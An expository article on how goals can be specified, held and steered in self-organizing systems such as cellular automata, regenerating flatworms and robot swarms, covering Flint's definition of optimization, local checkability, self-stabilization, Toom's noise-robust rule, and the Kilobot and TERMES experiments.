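# Specifying and steering goals in self-organizing systems without central control

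## Local rules, targets and what counts as holding a goal

A self-organizing system, such as a starling flock or an ant colony, consists of many similar parts that together produce an ordered whole, although no part directs the others. Each part follows a local update rule, which changes the part's state using only its own state and the states of its neighbours. A designer wants the whole system to take a certain form but can write only the rule for a part. Researchers study whether a person can still give such a system a target (a set of states of the whole system), whether the system keeps to that target under damage and noise, and how to move it to another.

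### Grids, swarms and worms

The simplest such system is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update in steps. In John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, every cell is live or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours, among the eight around it, stays live. A dead cell with exactly three comes alive. All other cells are dead at the next step. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, moves diagonally across the grid and keeps its form, even though nothing in the rule is specific to gliders.

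Lenia, which Bert Chan introduced in 2019, is a smoother relative of Conway's Game of Life in which each cell holds a number between 0 and 1. At every step, a cell takes a weighted average of its neighbourhood, feeds that average into a fixed growth function G, and adds a small fraction of the result to its own value. The update replaces A with clip(A + Δt · G(K∗A)), where K holds the weights, Δt is the small fraction, and "clip" keeps the number between 0 and 1. Some choices of K and G produce blobs that keep their shape as they travel across the grid. Conway and Chan chose rules and then observed the patterns they produced. With a neural cellular automaton (NCA), the designer instead chooses a picture first, then trains one small neural network, the same in every cell, until the grid grows that picture.

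A robot swarm is a group of many robots that sense and communicate over short distances and have no leader. A robot's only information may be its distance to the few robots beside it and the messages they send. The robots correspond to the cells, but they move, so their neighbours change, and they can slip, collide and run out of battery.

Living tissue regrows its form without any designer. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* (Lobo, Beane and Levin, 2012) reports that as little as 1/279th of a planarian, a small flatworm, can regrow into a whole worm within one to two weeks. Regeneration depends on neoblasts, stem cells that make up 20 to 30 percent of the worm's cells and are the only ones that divide. The wound closes within 45 minutes. Neoblasts throughout the body divide faster within six hours, and if the cut removed tissue, they also migrate to the wound by about 18 hours. A second burst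 of division there builds a bud of new cells, called the blastema, which is visible after two or three days. Some cells in the old tissue die, and the organs that the fragment kept shrink to suit its new size. Biologists call the anatomy at which regeneration stops the target morphology.

Salamanders do something similar with a lost limb. Skin cells cover the stump, and cells beneath them become less specialised and gather into a bud called a blastema, which grows into whatever is missing. A cut at the wrist leads to a new hand, while a cut near the shoulder leads to nearly a whole new limb.

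Neither animal exactly follows a purely local rule. Some signalling molecules act on cells a long way from their source, and Lobo and colleagues note that in planarians the nerve cords can signal to a wound whether the fragment still has its front end. Still, no organ controls the repair, since even a fragment with no brain regrows one.

### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a useful sense in which the worm has a goal. Flint calls a physical process an optimizing system if it moves predictably into a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, and still does so when perturbed on the way. A perturbation here is any disturbance from outside the rule, such as damage, noise, a drug or a broken part. The definition suits systems without a controller because it covers the whole system at once, without separating a component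 that optimizes from one that is optimized. One of the essay's examples is a tree, which regrows after someone cuts it at the base of the trunk, and in which it makes no sense to ask which part is in charge.

The idea is close to an older one from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Suppose a rule determines the next state of the whole system from its current state. An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, that nearby trajectories approach. Its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. A perturbation moves the system to another state, and the system returns to the attractor if that state is still in the basin. According to a critical review posted beneath Flint's essay, the clause about perturbations is therefore redundant. Formally that seems right, since Flint counts everything physical as part of the state, including the memory chips that hold a robot's program. For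 cells and robots, it is still useful to distinguish damage to the state, which the rule may undo, from damage to the rule itself.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes √2. It starts from the guess x = 1 and repeatedly steps down the slope of (x² − 2)², replacing x with x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2). If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program runs, later steps bring it back to 1.414. Flint gives the basin, the set of starting points that lead to √2, as every number the computer can represent, which is too broad. A value of −1 leads to −√2, the other low point of the same curve. From any value above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and the numbers grow without limit. Testing the program with only small perturbations would not reveal these exceptions.

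A ball in a bowl easily passes Flint's test. The basin is the inside of the bowl and the target is the bottom. If flicked, the ball returns to the bottom unless the flick sends it over the rim.

A thermostat counts as holding a goal only as part of a system that includes the heater and the room. The system brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window for a while, if the heater is strong enough for the weather.

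For the planarian, the basin includes viable fragments down to roughly 10,000 cells, and the target is the set of whole, well-proportioned worms. The target constrains size less tightly than layout, since a starved planarian shrinks and grows back when food returns.

A satellite does not count as holding a goal because, when pushed, it settles into a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. (Flint elsewhere gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a cyclic attractor, but an orbit that does not draw in neighbouring orbits is not an attractor.) A bottle cap does not count either, because it keeps water in the bottle but water outside does not move in, so the target is no smaller than the basin of attraction.

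### Objections to the definition

Flint gives no threshold for how small the target must be, and treats optimization as a matter of degree. One could try to measure the degree by dividing the size of the basin by the size of the target, but the result depends on how one describes the system. For example, if a grid has 100 cells, each live or dead, and every cell dies at the next step, all 2¹⁰⁰ states lead to the single blank state, so the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰. Doubling the number of cells raises the ratio to 2²⁰⁰, although clearing the larger grid is no more impressive. Such ratios are probably safe only for comparing systems that share a state space.

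Who picks the target is a harder question. The wiki page *Defining optimization*, from the research group Dovetail, notes that one could take any trajectory and call its exact outcome the thing the system was optimizing for. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that a rock can have the "goal" of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat the "goal" of setting the room to 20 degrees. It concludes that whether a system meaningfully pursues a goal depends on a standard that the observer brings. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises that stance as the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent, only the question of how well that description fits its behaviour.

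One reply is to accept the dependence and make it explicit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure relative to a known utility function (a score for each outcome) or a set of candidates. Flint's definition similarly lets the observer name a target and a class of perturbations in advance, then disturb the system. The system's response determines whether it holds that target. In the case of the broken thermostat, the observer could open a window. If the heater's output is stuck, the room stays cold and the attribution fails. If only the dial is stuck, the room returns to 20 degrees, so the system does hold that target, whatever its owner would prefer.

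Many people feel that a ball in a bowl has no goal, and that a definition that says it does must be wrong. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem and reviews attempts to solve it by adding conditions. One condition is that at least two independent variables must govern the system, but a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature meets it and seems no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Another is that two independent forces must restore the system, but a pendulum with a steel bob meets that condition if there is a magnet under it. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep mammalian blood at about 90 percent water, which is as good a case of goal-directedness as any. Requiring the causes to be complicated does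 not help either, since the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge could be used to set the temperature of the rubber band.

Bedau answers that goal-directed behaviour must be good for something or someone. A marble in a bowl has no goal, but it would be part of a system with one if it sat inside a creature that used it as an organ of balance. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, instead reserves the word "goal" for attractors far from equilibrium, roughly those that a flow of energy sustains. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that this excludes Lenia, which behaves richly but has no explicit energy variable. The remaining option is to include the ball, as *Defining optimization* and Flint both do. Flint ranks it as a weak case because it withstands so few kinds of disturbance. If the ball were changed to a cube, for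 example, it would stop rolling. With a robot added to get the ball to the bottom, the system could cope with barriers as well.

For deciding whether one can give a system a target, a definition that counts the ball as goal-directed seems best. Bedau's marble moves the same way before and after it becomes an organ, so a test of behaviour cannot detect the difference that Bedau cares about. Bedau also objects that, without a condition about value, a malfunctioning system would count as directed at the wrong goal. For an engineer this is an advantage, because some systems do reliably return to the wrong state, and engineers need a way to describe them. The definition does not establish agency. The review of Flint's essay argues that an agent must also learn, so that it can steer towards an outcome in surroundings that nobody specified beforehand, and the definition does not require this.

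### Goals without awareness

"Goal" here describes a system's behaviour and does not imply awareness, intention or an inner picture of the end state. The usage goes back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control. Principia Cybernetica's *Goal-directedness* defines a goal as a state of affairs that a system tries to achieve and maintain despite perturbations, though "tries" implies more than the definition needs. Whether living tissue stores a record of its target has to be tested by experiment, because the behaviour alone does not settle it.

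Cool and colleagues found that some of Lenia's travelling patterns tend to avoid danger, although the rule contains no representation of it. They took four patterns and blanked out regions of the grid, so that cells near a region computed their averages from the remaining cells only. They started each pattern in the centre of ten such environments, facing each of 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blank regions, which could destroy them, and the fourth usually died on contact. To find the cause, the researchers placed a small blank patch at each point of each pattern's body. A patch on the right flank turned the pattern left, and the largest turns came from spots close to those where the same patch killed the pattern or kept it from recovering.

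They explain this by the pattern's attractor, which fixes its shape but not its heading, because the rule treats all directions alike. A pattern may therefore head in a different direction after it recovers its shape from a disturbance. On their account, these particular patterns just happen to turn away from the disturbance, though an observer who saw only the trajectories might well have thought the patterns were afraid.

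### Reaching, retention, repair and steering

In Lenia's case, the system returns to its target shape but not to its target heading. The word "goal" is also ambiguous because it covers four demands that a system can meet separately. Reaching means getting to the target from the starting state. Retention means staying there long afterwards if undamaged. Repair means returning after damage, and steering means moving a running system to a different target without rebuilding it.

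Reaching a target, staying at it and recovering from a disturbance are separate properties. A soufflé reaches the right height and then sinks. A house of cards can stand for days in still air, but it does not rebuild itself if something knocks it down. The program for √2 corrects an overwritten guess while it runs, but it stops once the slope is nearly zero, and any error introduced after that remains. Retention also needs a time limit to be meaningful. Flint concedes that every optimizing system eventually runs down, and suggests stating the definition up to some time T or assuming an outside source of power.

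The ball in the bowl does well on everything except steering, since giving it a new resting place means reshaping the bowl, whereas a thermostat only needs its dial turned. Flint's essay calls this property retargetability and compares a robot with a tree. Changing a few memory registers is enough to make the robot move a vase to a different spot, but making the tree grow leaves of a different shape would require changing the genetic code in all of its cells at once. Systems without a controller, such as a swarm or a grid of cells, are more like the tree. They have no single register that holds the goal, so steering them means reaching every part or finding a few parts whose change spreads to the rest.

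### Intended, specified and held targets

It also matters which of three targets one means. The intended target is what the designer wants, the specified target is what the objective or rule states, and the held target is what the system returns to after a disturbance. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* makes nearly the same distinction for trained systems, separating the task the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system does.

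Suppose a family wants the bedroom at 20 degrees and sets the thermostat, which is in the hall, to 20. A lamp beneath the thermostat warms its sensor by two degrees. The intended target is a bedroom at 20, the specified target is a hall at 20, and the held target is a hall at 18. If someone opens the front door for a minute, the hall will reliably return to 18. Moving the lamp would make the held target match the specified one, but the bedroom might still be cold.

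The two gaps need different remedies, and a system can have one without the other. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term specification gaming for behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses its purpose. For example, a student rewarded for good homework might copy someone else's answers. The student fully meets the specified target, and the fault lies in what the teacher chose to reward.

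A worm has no designer, so only the held target applies to it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes biological goals in general this way: an organism's most basic goal is its own continuation, which its own organization generates, whereas an outside observer usually specifies a machine's goal in advance. The other two senses, the intended and the specified target, apply when a person wants something from the worm. An experimenter who wants a two-headed worm has an intended target, but has a specified one only after finding a way to express it to the cells.

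## Checking that local rules can reach and keep the target

Some targets are unreachable by any local update rule, and a designer can often discover this by hand. Checking every possible state of the whole system by computer is rarely feasible. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for models close to the robots' real controllers, such checking had been feasible only for fewer than four robots. Arguments about neighbourhoods scale better because the number of possible neighbourhoods does not grow with the number of parts.

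### Local checkability

Suppose a line of cells, each black or white, has to form a pattern and then stop changing. A cell keeps its colour when the rule, applied to its neighbourhood, returns that same colour. If this is true of every cell in a wrong pattern, the line will never leave that pattern.

*Automated Global-to-Local Programming in 1-D Spatial Multi-Agent Systems* (Yamins and Nagpal, 2008) gives a test that can rule out patterns no local rule can reach and keep. A pattern is locally checkable if there is a list of permitted neighbourhoods, all of some fixed radius, with two properties. Any line that contains only permitted neighbourhoods must show the pattern, and for every length at which the pattern exists, at least one line of that length must contain only permitted neighbourhoods. If a local rule brings the line to the pattern from every starting state, the neighbourhoods it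 leaves unchanged form such a list. A pattern that is not locally checkable therefore has no such rule.

"Every third cell black" passes the test. Take a line that repeats black, white, white from the left end to the right. If a neighbourhood reaches one cell to each side, only five kinds occur:

- the first cell, black, with white to its right
- a black cell with white on both sides
- a white cell with black to its left and white to its right
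- a white cell with white to its left and black to its right
- the last cell, white, with white to its left

These five can form no other line. A rule that builds the pattern is just as short, though it uses the two cells to the left. The first cell turns black and the second white. Every later cell turns black if the two cells to its left are both white, and white otherwise. The first cell is correct from its first update onwards, and each later cell is correct from its next update after the cell to its left becomes correct, whatever order the cells update in. If someone recolours a few cells later, the same left-to-right corrections repair them.

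The pattern "every fourth cell black" already requires a larger radius or more states. With two colours and a radius of one, the middle cell of each three white cells has white on both sides, so the list must permit that neighbourhood, which also permits a white stretch of any length. Yamins and Nagpal show that two-colour cells need a radius of two for this pattern. Cells with four states that repeat 1, 2, 3, 4 need a radius of only one. More memory can generally make up for a shorter view, and vice versa.

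No list of permitted neighbourhoods can specify "left half black, right half white", whatever the radius. With a radius of ten, for example, a line of 50 black and 50 white cells contains the same neighbourhoods as a line of 60 black and 40 white: the two ends, solid black, solid white, and the cells around the boundary. Any list that permits the first line therefore also permits the second.

Adding a fixed number of states that do not show in the colour does not help, even though a cell could use them to store a rough position. The proof is a version of the pumping argument from formal language theory. Yamins (2007), in *Tutorial Notes*, draws the permitted neighbourhoods as points, with an arrow from one to another if the two can sit side by side. A correct line is then a path along the arrows. With m states per cell and radius r, there are at most m^(2r+1) full neighbourhoods, so a path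 through a long enough black half must visit some point twice. With four states and a radius of one, for example, there are at most 64 neighbourhoods, and a black half of 66 cells is long enough. The stretch between the two visits is a loop. Going round it two extra times adds black cells, keeps the length even and introduces no new neighbourhood, so the result is a wrong line in which no cell will change.

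The argument assumes that each cell has a fixed number of states and that the cells come to rest. A designer could give up either assumption. If each cell can store its distance from both ends, it can compare the two and choose its colour, but the number of states then has to grow with the line. If the cells don't have to come to rest and all update at the same moment, the left end can send out two signals, one that moves a cell every step and one that moves a cell every three steps. The fast signal bounces off the right end and meets the slow one in the middle. This reaches the target but doesn't repair later damage. If someone then moves the boundary ten cells, no neighbourhood looks wrong. To repair the pattern, the left end would have to keep sending signals forever, and the cells would have to stay in step.

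For lines, Yamins and Nagpal also prove the converse, that every locally checkable pattern has a rule that reaches it from any start. Their general rule extends a correct patch to the right, one cell at a time. When the list permits more than one continuation, as in a line of blocks of three followed by blocks of four, the patch can reach the right end with a block unfinished. A signal then travels back to the nearest place where another choice remains and switches to that choice, and the patch grows again. This brute-force search can take exponentially long, although Yamins gives faster versions.

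In two dimensions, a target still has to be locally checkable, but building the rule is harder. Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2018) apply the same idea to a robot swarm in *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm of Anonymous, Homogeneous, Non-Communicating, Reactive Robots*. They treat the permitted neighbourhoods as puzzle pieces and check whether these fit together in only one way. If they also fit together in a wrong way, the robots' sensors have too short a range for that target.

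### Identical parts

A target can pass this test and still be unreachable from some starting states. In a ring of nine white cells that all apply the same deterministic rule at the same time, every cell has the same neighbourhood, so every cell takes the same new state. This repeats at each step, so the cells always match. The whole ring can turn black or blink, but it can never have only every third cell black. Dana Angluin gave the general form of this argument in 1980, for networks of identical processors.

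A line avoids the problem because its end cells have only one neighbour. The rule for "every third cell black" also depends on cells being able to tell left from right. Coppola and colleagues similarly assume that their robots share a common direction, such as north, which a magnetic sensor can provide. Without it, the robots can form fewer patterns.

On a ring, the designer has to introduce a difference between cells, for example with a seed, a cell that starts in a special state. The seed's neighbours then have different neighbourhoods from the rest, and the difference spreads outwards. Neural cellular automata usually grow from a seed, and some robot swarms form around a few seed robots. But repair may then depend on the seed. If damage destroys it and leaves all the cells alike, the designer has to introduce a difference again.

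Randomness is the other way to make identical cells differ. If two identical cells each toss a coin, they differ with probability one half, and the chance that they still match after ten tosses is 1 in 1,024. Updating the cells one at a time in random order also works, since the first cell to change then differs from the others. However, the designer can no longer choose which cells end up black, and can guarantee success only with probability one, not by any particular step.

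Neither method works for a target that is not locally checkable, such as a ring with exactly one black cell. A large ring with two black cells far apart contains the same neighbourhoods. Only a pattern that keeps moving can rule out the second black cell.

### Self-stabilization

In 1974 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, considered machines that must take turns, with no controller to say whose turn it is. He divided the states of the whole system into legitimate and illegitimate ones. Here a state is legitimate if exactly one machine may move, or, as later writers put it, holds the token. A self-stabilizing system has two properties:

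- **Closure:** every move from a legitimate state leads to a legitimate state.
- **Convergence:** from any state at all, the system reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves.

The legitimate states thus form an attractor whose basin is the entire state space. The definition in Dijkstra (1982), *Self-Stabilization in Spite of Distributed Control*, requires this no matter which permitted move comes next.

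Consider four machines in a ring, numbered 0 to 3, each of which stores a value from 0 to 3. Machines 1, 2 and 3 hold a token when their value differs from that of the machine before them, and they move by copying that value. Machine 0 does the opposite. It holds a token when its value equals machine 3's, and it moves by adding 1, with 3 going back to 0. Suppose a fault leaves the values 1, 0, 3, 1, so that all four machines hold a token. One possible sequence of moves is:

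| Machine that moves | Values of machines 0, 1, 2, 3 | Machines with a token |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1, 0, 3, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 0 | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 0, 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 0, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |

After the fourth move there is one token, and from then on it travels round the ring.

Any other order of moves ends the same way. The ring always has at least one token, because if machines 1 to 3 have none, all four values are equal and machine 0 has one. A move never increases the number of tokens, since it removes the mover's token and can create one only at the next machine. So once the ring has exactly one token, it always will, which is the closure property.

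The system converges because machine 0 eventually takes a value that no other machine holds. Machines 1 to 3 store at most three of the four possible values, so at least one is missing among them, and machine 0 reaches a missing value by counting upwards. It cannot move again until machine 3 has that value too, and the value can get there only through machines 1 and 2. By then all four values are equal, which leaves a single token.

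The ring avoids both earlier obstacles. Machine 0 follows a different rule, which breaks the symmetry, and the token keeps moving, so the ring cannot stop in a state with two tokens. This version needs more states per machine as the ring grows, but another of Dijkstra's protocols needs only three at any size.

*Dijkstra's stabilizing token ring algorithm* (2015) explains that the approach is appealing because the designer does not have to work out how much harm each kind of fault can do. The proof already covers arbitrary corruption of the state. It does not cover damage to the rules. If machine 2 stops copying, for example, the token gets stuck there. The proof also does not guarantee correct behaviour during recovery, when several machines may act as if it were their turn. The system can recover only if the faults pause for long enough.

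### Memory under permanent noise

In many systems, faults keep occurring. If every cell has a small chance of taking the wrong state after each update, no picture can stay perfect, so the most one can ask is that most cells are right at any given time. The simplest such target is a single bit, stored by starting the grid all white or all black. The grid keeps the bit if, after a long run, the majority colour still matches the start. Noise will eventually flip the majority on any finite grid, so the test is whether the time this takes grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

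A line of cells cannot preserve a bit, stored as all white or all black, against noise if each cell just takes the majority colour among itself and its two neighbours. Gács (2023) explains why in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*. Noise will occasionally produce an island of, say, ten black cells in a white line. The vote leaves the island unchanged, since each cell at its edge has a neighbour of its own colour. Noise moves the two edges back and forth at random, so the island's length follows a random walk. The island eventually vanishes, but the expected time is infinite, and new islands appear in the meantime.

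On a square grid, each cell could take the majority colour among itself and its four neighbours. A square black island does not shrink under this rule either, because a corner cell and two of its neighbours are black, which gives black three of the five votes. Unbiased noise wears the corners away and removes an island of side n in about n² steps, so the edges retreat at a speed of about 1/n. Noise slightly biased towards black pushes the edges outwards at a constant speed. Large islands then grow, and a large enough grid will always produce one. Gács notes that nobody has settled whether this rule keeps the bit, even for unbiased noise.

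Andrei Toom's rule, from the 1970s, gives each cell the majority colour among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. Any black island fits inside a right-angled triangle with the right angle at the bottom left. Every cell on the triangle's sloping side has white to its north and east, so it turns white, and the triangle loses one layer per step, whatever its size. A black square of ten by ten cells disappears in 19 steps, whereas under the five-cell vote it would stay for ever. Weak noise slows the shrinking but does not stop it, even if all the noise favours black. In 1985, Charles Bennett and Geoffrey Grinstein pointed out that Toom's rule keeps either colour across a range of biases, while symmetric voting can do so at best when the two colours are exactly balanced.

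Toom also found a general test that can be done on squared paper. It applies to two-colour rules in which turning more neighbours black never turns a cell white. One lists the smallest groups of voters that force a cell to be white when they are all white, then draws the shape that each group spans, such as a line segment or a triangle. The rule erases every finite black island exactly when no point lies in all of these shapes. For Toom's rule, any two of the three voters are enough, so the shapes are the three sides of a triangle, which have no point in common. For the five-cell vote, any three voters are enough, and every resulting shape contains the centre cell. Toom proved that a rule that passes keeps an all-white grid mostly white under any sufficiently weak noise, biased or not. To store a bit, a rule must also pass with the colours swapped.

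Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, found an even simpler criterion for majority votes within a three-by-three block. With simultaneous updates, such a vote is a robust memory if and only if the set of voters changes when rotated by half a turn. One of their rules, with five voters, tolerated noise on about 26 percent of updates, compared with about 14 percent for Toom's rule. This noise gives a cell a random colour, so half of the hits do no harm. When the noise always pushed towards the same colour, the five-voter rule tolerated only about 4 percent, so testing it only with unbiased noise would have greatly overstated its robustness.

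Training can occasionally find such rules too. Pajouheshgar and colleagues trained small neural networks to erase large islands under noise. Of 1,000 runs, 37 produced a robust memory, and none of those 37 rules was a majority vote.

### Clocks, dimensions and noise levels

Toom's theorem assumes that all cells update at once, but cells in tissue and robots do not. *Squeezing codes* (Lake and Ro, 2025) shows how much this can matter. In one of its rules, black spreads sideways and white spreads up and down, so a black island flattens until it disappears and a white one narrows until it disappears. In simulations, this rule kept its stored bit when cells updated at random times. A related rule, which provably keeps its bit with a shared clock, lost it almost immediately without the clock, even with no noise.

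Chakraborty and Lee (2026), in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*, have since proved that the first rule works without a clock, even if the sideways and vertical updates happen at somewhat different rates. The rule works in two dimensions but fails in three. They also give a new rule that provably works in both.

No one-dimensional rule of the kind that Toom's test covers can store a bit under noise. Gács showed in 1986 that another kind of one-dimensional rule can, disproving a long-standing conjecture that none could. In his automaton, blocks of cells simulate the cells of a second error-correcting automaton, whose own blocks simulate a third, and so on without end. Each level deals with larger and rarer errors than the one below. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* extends the result to cells without a shared clock. The construction is of little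 use to a designer, however. Lake and Ro describe it as too complicated to have been implemented numerically, and *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) presents only a partial simulation.

More practical is a method that Gács and John Reif published in 1988 for protecting more than one bit. They start with any one-dimensional automaton and replace each of its cells with a whole plane of copies. At every step, Toom's rule first corrects errors within each plane, and then the original rule acts across the planes. A computation that uses S cells for T steps needs only about log²(ST) copies of each. In principle, then, local rules can hold a complicated target under permanent noise, at the price of redundancy. Trained neural cellular automata come with no such proof, so researchers measure how long they keep their picture, as Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026) do in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural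 Cellular Automata?*

Simulations can mislead here in two ways. The first is by using grids that are too small. *Brownian ratchets and pumps universally simulate many-body active dynamics* (2026) describes a physical version of Toom's rule, built from devices that turn random jostling into directed motion. At settings that give good memory, how long the memory lasts should grow exponentially with grid size. At bad settings it also grows exponentially at first, but falls to a plateau beyond a critical size, so the two cases could not be distinguished by testing small grids alone.

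The second is the assumption that less noise is always safer. *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (Marsan, Sablik and Törmä, 2025) gives a counterexample, built by adding a layer of counters to Gács's automaton. Each counter causes an error in its cell at regular intervals. Moderate noise keeps the counters out of sync, so their errors are scattered and easy to correct. At very low noise, long stretches of counters synchronize and erase all their cells at once, so the automaton loses its memory. Marsan and colleagues designed their automaton to fail this way, but one of the rules Pajouheshgar and colleagues obtained by training also keeps its bit only when there is some noise.

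### A checklist for a proposed target

1. List every neighbourhood that occurs in the correct states, and look for a wrong state made up of the same ones. If there is one, widen the neighbourhood, add states, let the pattern keep moving or choose another target.
2. Check whether the starting state, the rule and the timing treat all parts alike. If so, add a seed or randomness, and work out what happens if damage removes the seed.
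3. Define the legitimate states. Prove closure, then prove convergence from every state that damage could leave behind.
4. If the noise never stops, check that islands of every wrong state shrink at a speed that does not fall with their size, including when the noise favours them.
5. Do all this for the timing and number of dimensions of the real system, and simulate it at several sizes and noise levels.

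## Deriving robot rules from a target shape

Once a target passes these checks, the designer still needs a rule that produces it. For robots, the designer can give each one a picture of the finished shape, have a compiler turn the shape into building instructions, or use no picture and let the robots gather wherever a pattern forms among them. The founding experiments date from 2014 to 2018.

### A picture in every robot

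In 2014, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard presented a swarm of 1,024 robots that arranges itself into flat shapes. Robohub's *Thousand-robot swarm self-assembles into arbitrary shapes* (2014) mentions a star, a wrench and the letter K. The robots, called Kilobots, are about three centimetres across and slide over a table on three stiff legs by vibrating. They exchange infrared messages over about ten centimetres. A robot can estimate how far away a sender is from the strength of its message, but not in which direction.

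Every robot runs the same program, which includes the picture. The robots start tightly packed in a blob. An experimenter places four specially programmed seed robots against its edge, which fixes where the shape will form and which way it will point. Assembly then goes as follows:

1. The seeds send out a number, and each robot that passes it on adds one. A robot's number therefore gives its distance from the seeds in hops. This is the gradient. By comparing its number with its neighbours', a robot can detect that it is on the outer edge of the blob.
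2. A random selection of the edge robots starts moving, since moving them all at once would cause a jam. Each keeps a steady distance from the stationary robots beside it, and so follows the edge of the blob round to the seeds.
3. A moving robot computes its coordinates from its distances to at least three stationary robots that already have theirs. At first, only the seeds do.
4. Once its coordinates fall inside the picture, the robot keeps following the edge of the robots already there. It stops for good when it is about to leave the picture again, or when it is next to a stopped robot with the same hop number. The shape fills up in layers.

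The third step needs three reference robots because distances to only two leave two possible positions. A robot that is 5 units from a seed at (0, 0) and 3 units from one at (4, 0) could be at (4, 3) or (4, −3). Its distance to a third seed at (0, 3) shows which is correct, since that seed is 4 units from the first point and about 7.2 from the second. Three reference robots in a straight line would not work, because each would be equally far from both possible positions.

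The two runs with all 1,024 robots took about 12 hours each. These and 11 runs with smaller swarms all completed the shape without human help. In ten of the smaller runs, about 100 robots formed the same rectangle with similar accuracy, though they packed together differently each time. Assembly time grows in proportion to the number of robots because they move into place roughly in single file. Divband Soorati, Heinrich and colleagues (2019), in *Photomorphogenesis for robot self-assembly*, count this scaling as a limitation by the standards of swarm robotics.

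To measure accuracy, Rubenstein's team compared each robot's true position, taken from a camera, with the position the robot had computed. The match was good but not perfect, and some shapes came out warped. Later robots use earlier ones as reference points, so if a few settle slightly out of place, the error is passed on and a whole arm of the shape can bend. The robots in that arm may still compute that they are inside the picture, because the target is specified in the swarm's own coordinates even though the intended target is a shape on the table.

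A thousand robots running for hours also produce faults that rarely occur in a small group, such as motors failing or robots pushing others out of place. A Kilobot cannot sense either fault directly, but it can infer it because both change the distances between neighbours in predictable ways. A stuck robot can then restart its motors or signal the others to go round it, and a pushed robot can recompute its position. A robot that fails but keeps sending plausible messages is harder to handle. The team left recovery from large-scale damage to future work. The proof that the algorithm forms the right shape covers only shapes without holes, with some further restrictions that leave room for robots to follow the edge. It also assumes better-behaved robots than real Kilobots.

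Gauci, Nagpal and Rubenstein, in *Programmable Self-Disassembly for Shape Formation in Large-Scale Robot Collectives*, made shape formation about ten times faster by removing robots instead of adding them. Their 725 Kilobots start in a block that contains three seed robots. The robots compute their coordinates while stationary, and those outside the target shape then leave by moving towards or away from a lamp. One starfish shape took 90 minutes to form.

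The robots must not start to leave until all of them have coordinates, but no robot can see the whole block. Each robot without coordinates therefore sends the number 0, and every other robot sends one more than the lowest number it receives. A single 0 keeps all the numbers low. When the last 0 disappears, the numbers climb past a threshold and the robots begin to leave. One robot that never obtains its coordinates can therefore hold up the whole swarm, although this happened rarely. The lamp also restricts the choice of shape, since surplus robots need a clear straight path towards or away from it. A spiral, for example, would trap some of them.

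### Rules from a compiler

In TERMES, a system inspired by termites, robots build with bricks instead of their own bodies. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014) demonstrated it with three robots in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*. A robot carries one brick at a time and can climb up or down by one brick's height, but it cannot force a brick into a gap between two others. The robots coordinate by examining the bricks around them and inferring what the others have already done, which biologists call stigmergy.

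Before building starts, a compiler turns the desired structure into a map that every robot carries. The map gives the final height of the stack at each site, and an arrow between each pair of neighbouring sites shows the only direction in which robots may travel between them. The arrows make each row grow outwards from a single brick, so that no gap is left in the middle. They must not form a loop, and every site must lie on a route from the first brick to an exit, with no step on the route higher than one brick.

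A robot finds the first brick, which is marked, climbs onto it and follows the arrows, counting bricks to keep track of its position. It may put its brick on the site that it has just left if three conditions hold:

- The site is still below its final height.
- Every site with an arrow pointing to it is either higher or finished.
- Every site that its own arrows point to is level with it, except where the final structure will have a step too high to climb.

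Suppose four sites in a row have final heights of 1, 2, 2 and 1, and only the first site has its brick. Robots can add one brick to the second site, but not another yet, because that would leave a drop of two bricks to the empty third site. Once the third site has a brick, robots can finish the second. They can finish the third only after placing a brick on the fourth.

Werfel and colleagues prove that any number of robots following this rule will complete the structure. The main risk is deadlock, in which every unfinished site is waiting for another. A site can be waiting either for a lower site that its arrows point to or for an equally high site whose arrow points to it. A chain of waiting sites therefore leads downwards or, at the same height, back along the arrows. Since the structure has a bottom and the arrows have no loops, the chain must end at a site that can take a brick now. The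 same conditions ensure that the robots never build a cliff across one of their own routes.

The compiler must reject any structure that no arrangement of arrows works for. A lone tower three bricks high fails because no robot could climb it. The hardware also rules out corridors too narrow for a robot carrying a brick, and overhangs, since every brick has to rest on the ground or on other bricks. The compiler tries an arrangement and backtracks when it fails, so it either finds one that works or establishes that none exists for the chosen starting brick. In the worst case the search takes exponential time, although it seems to be much faster for typical structures.

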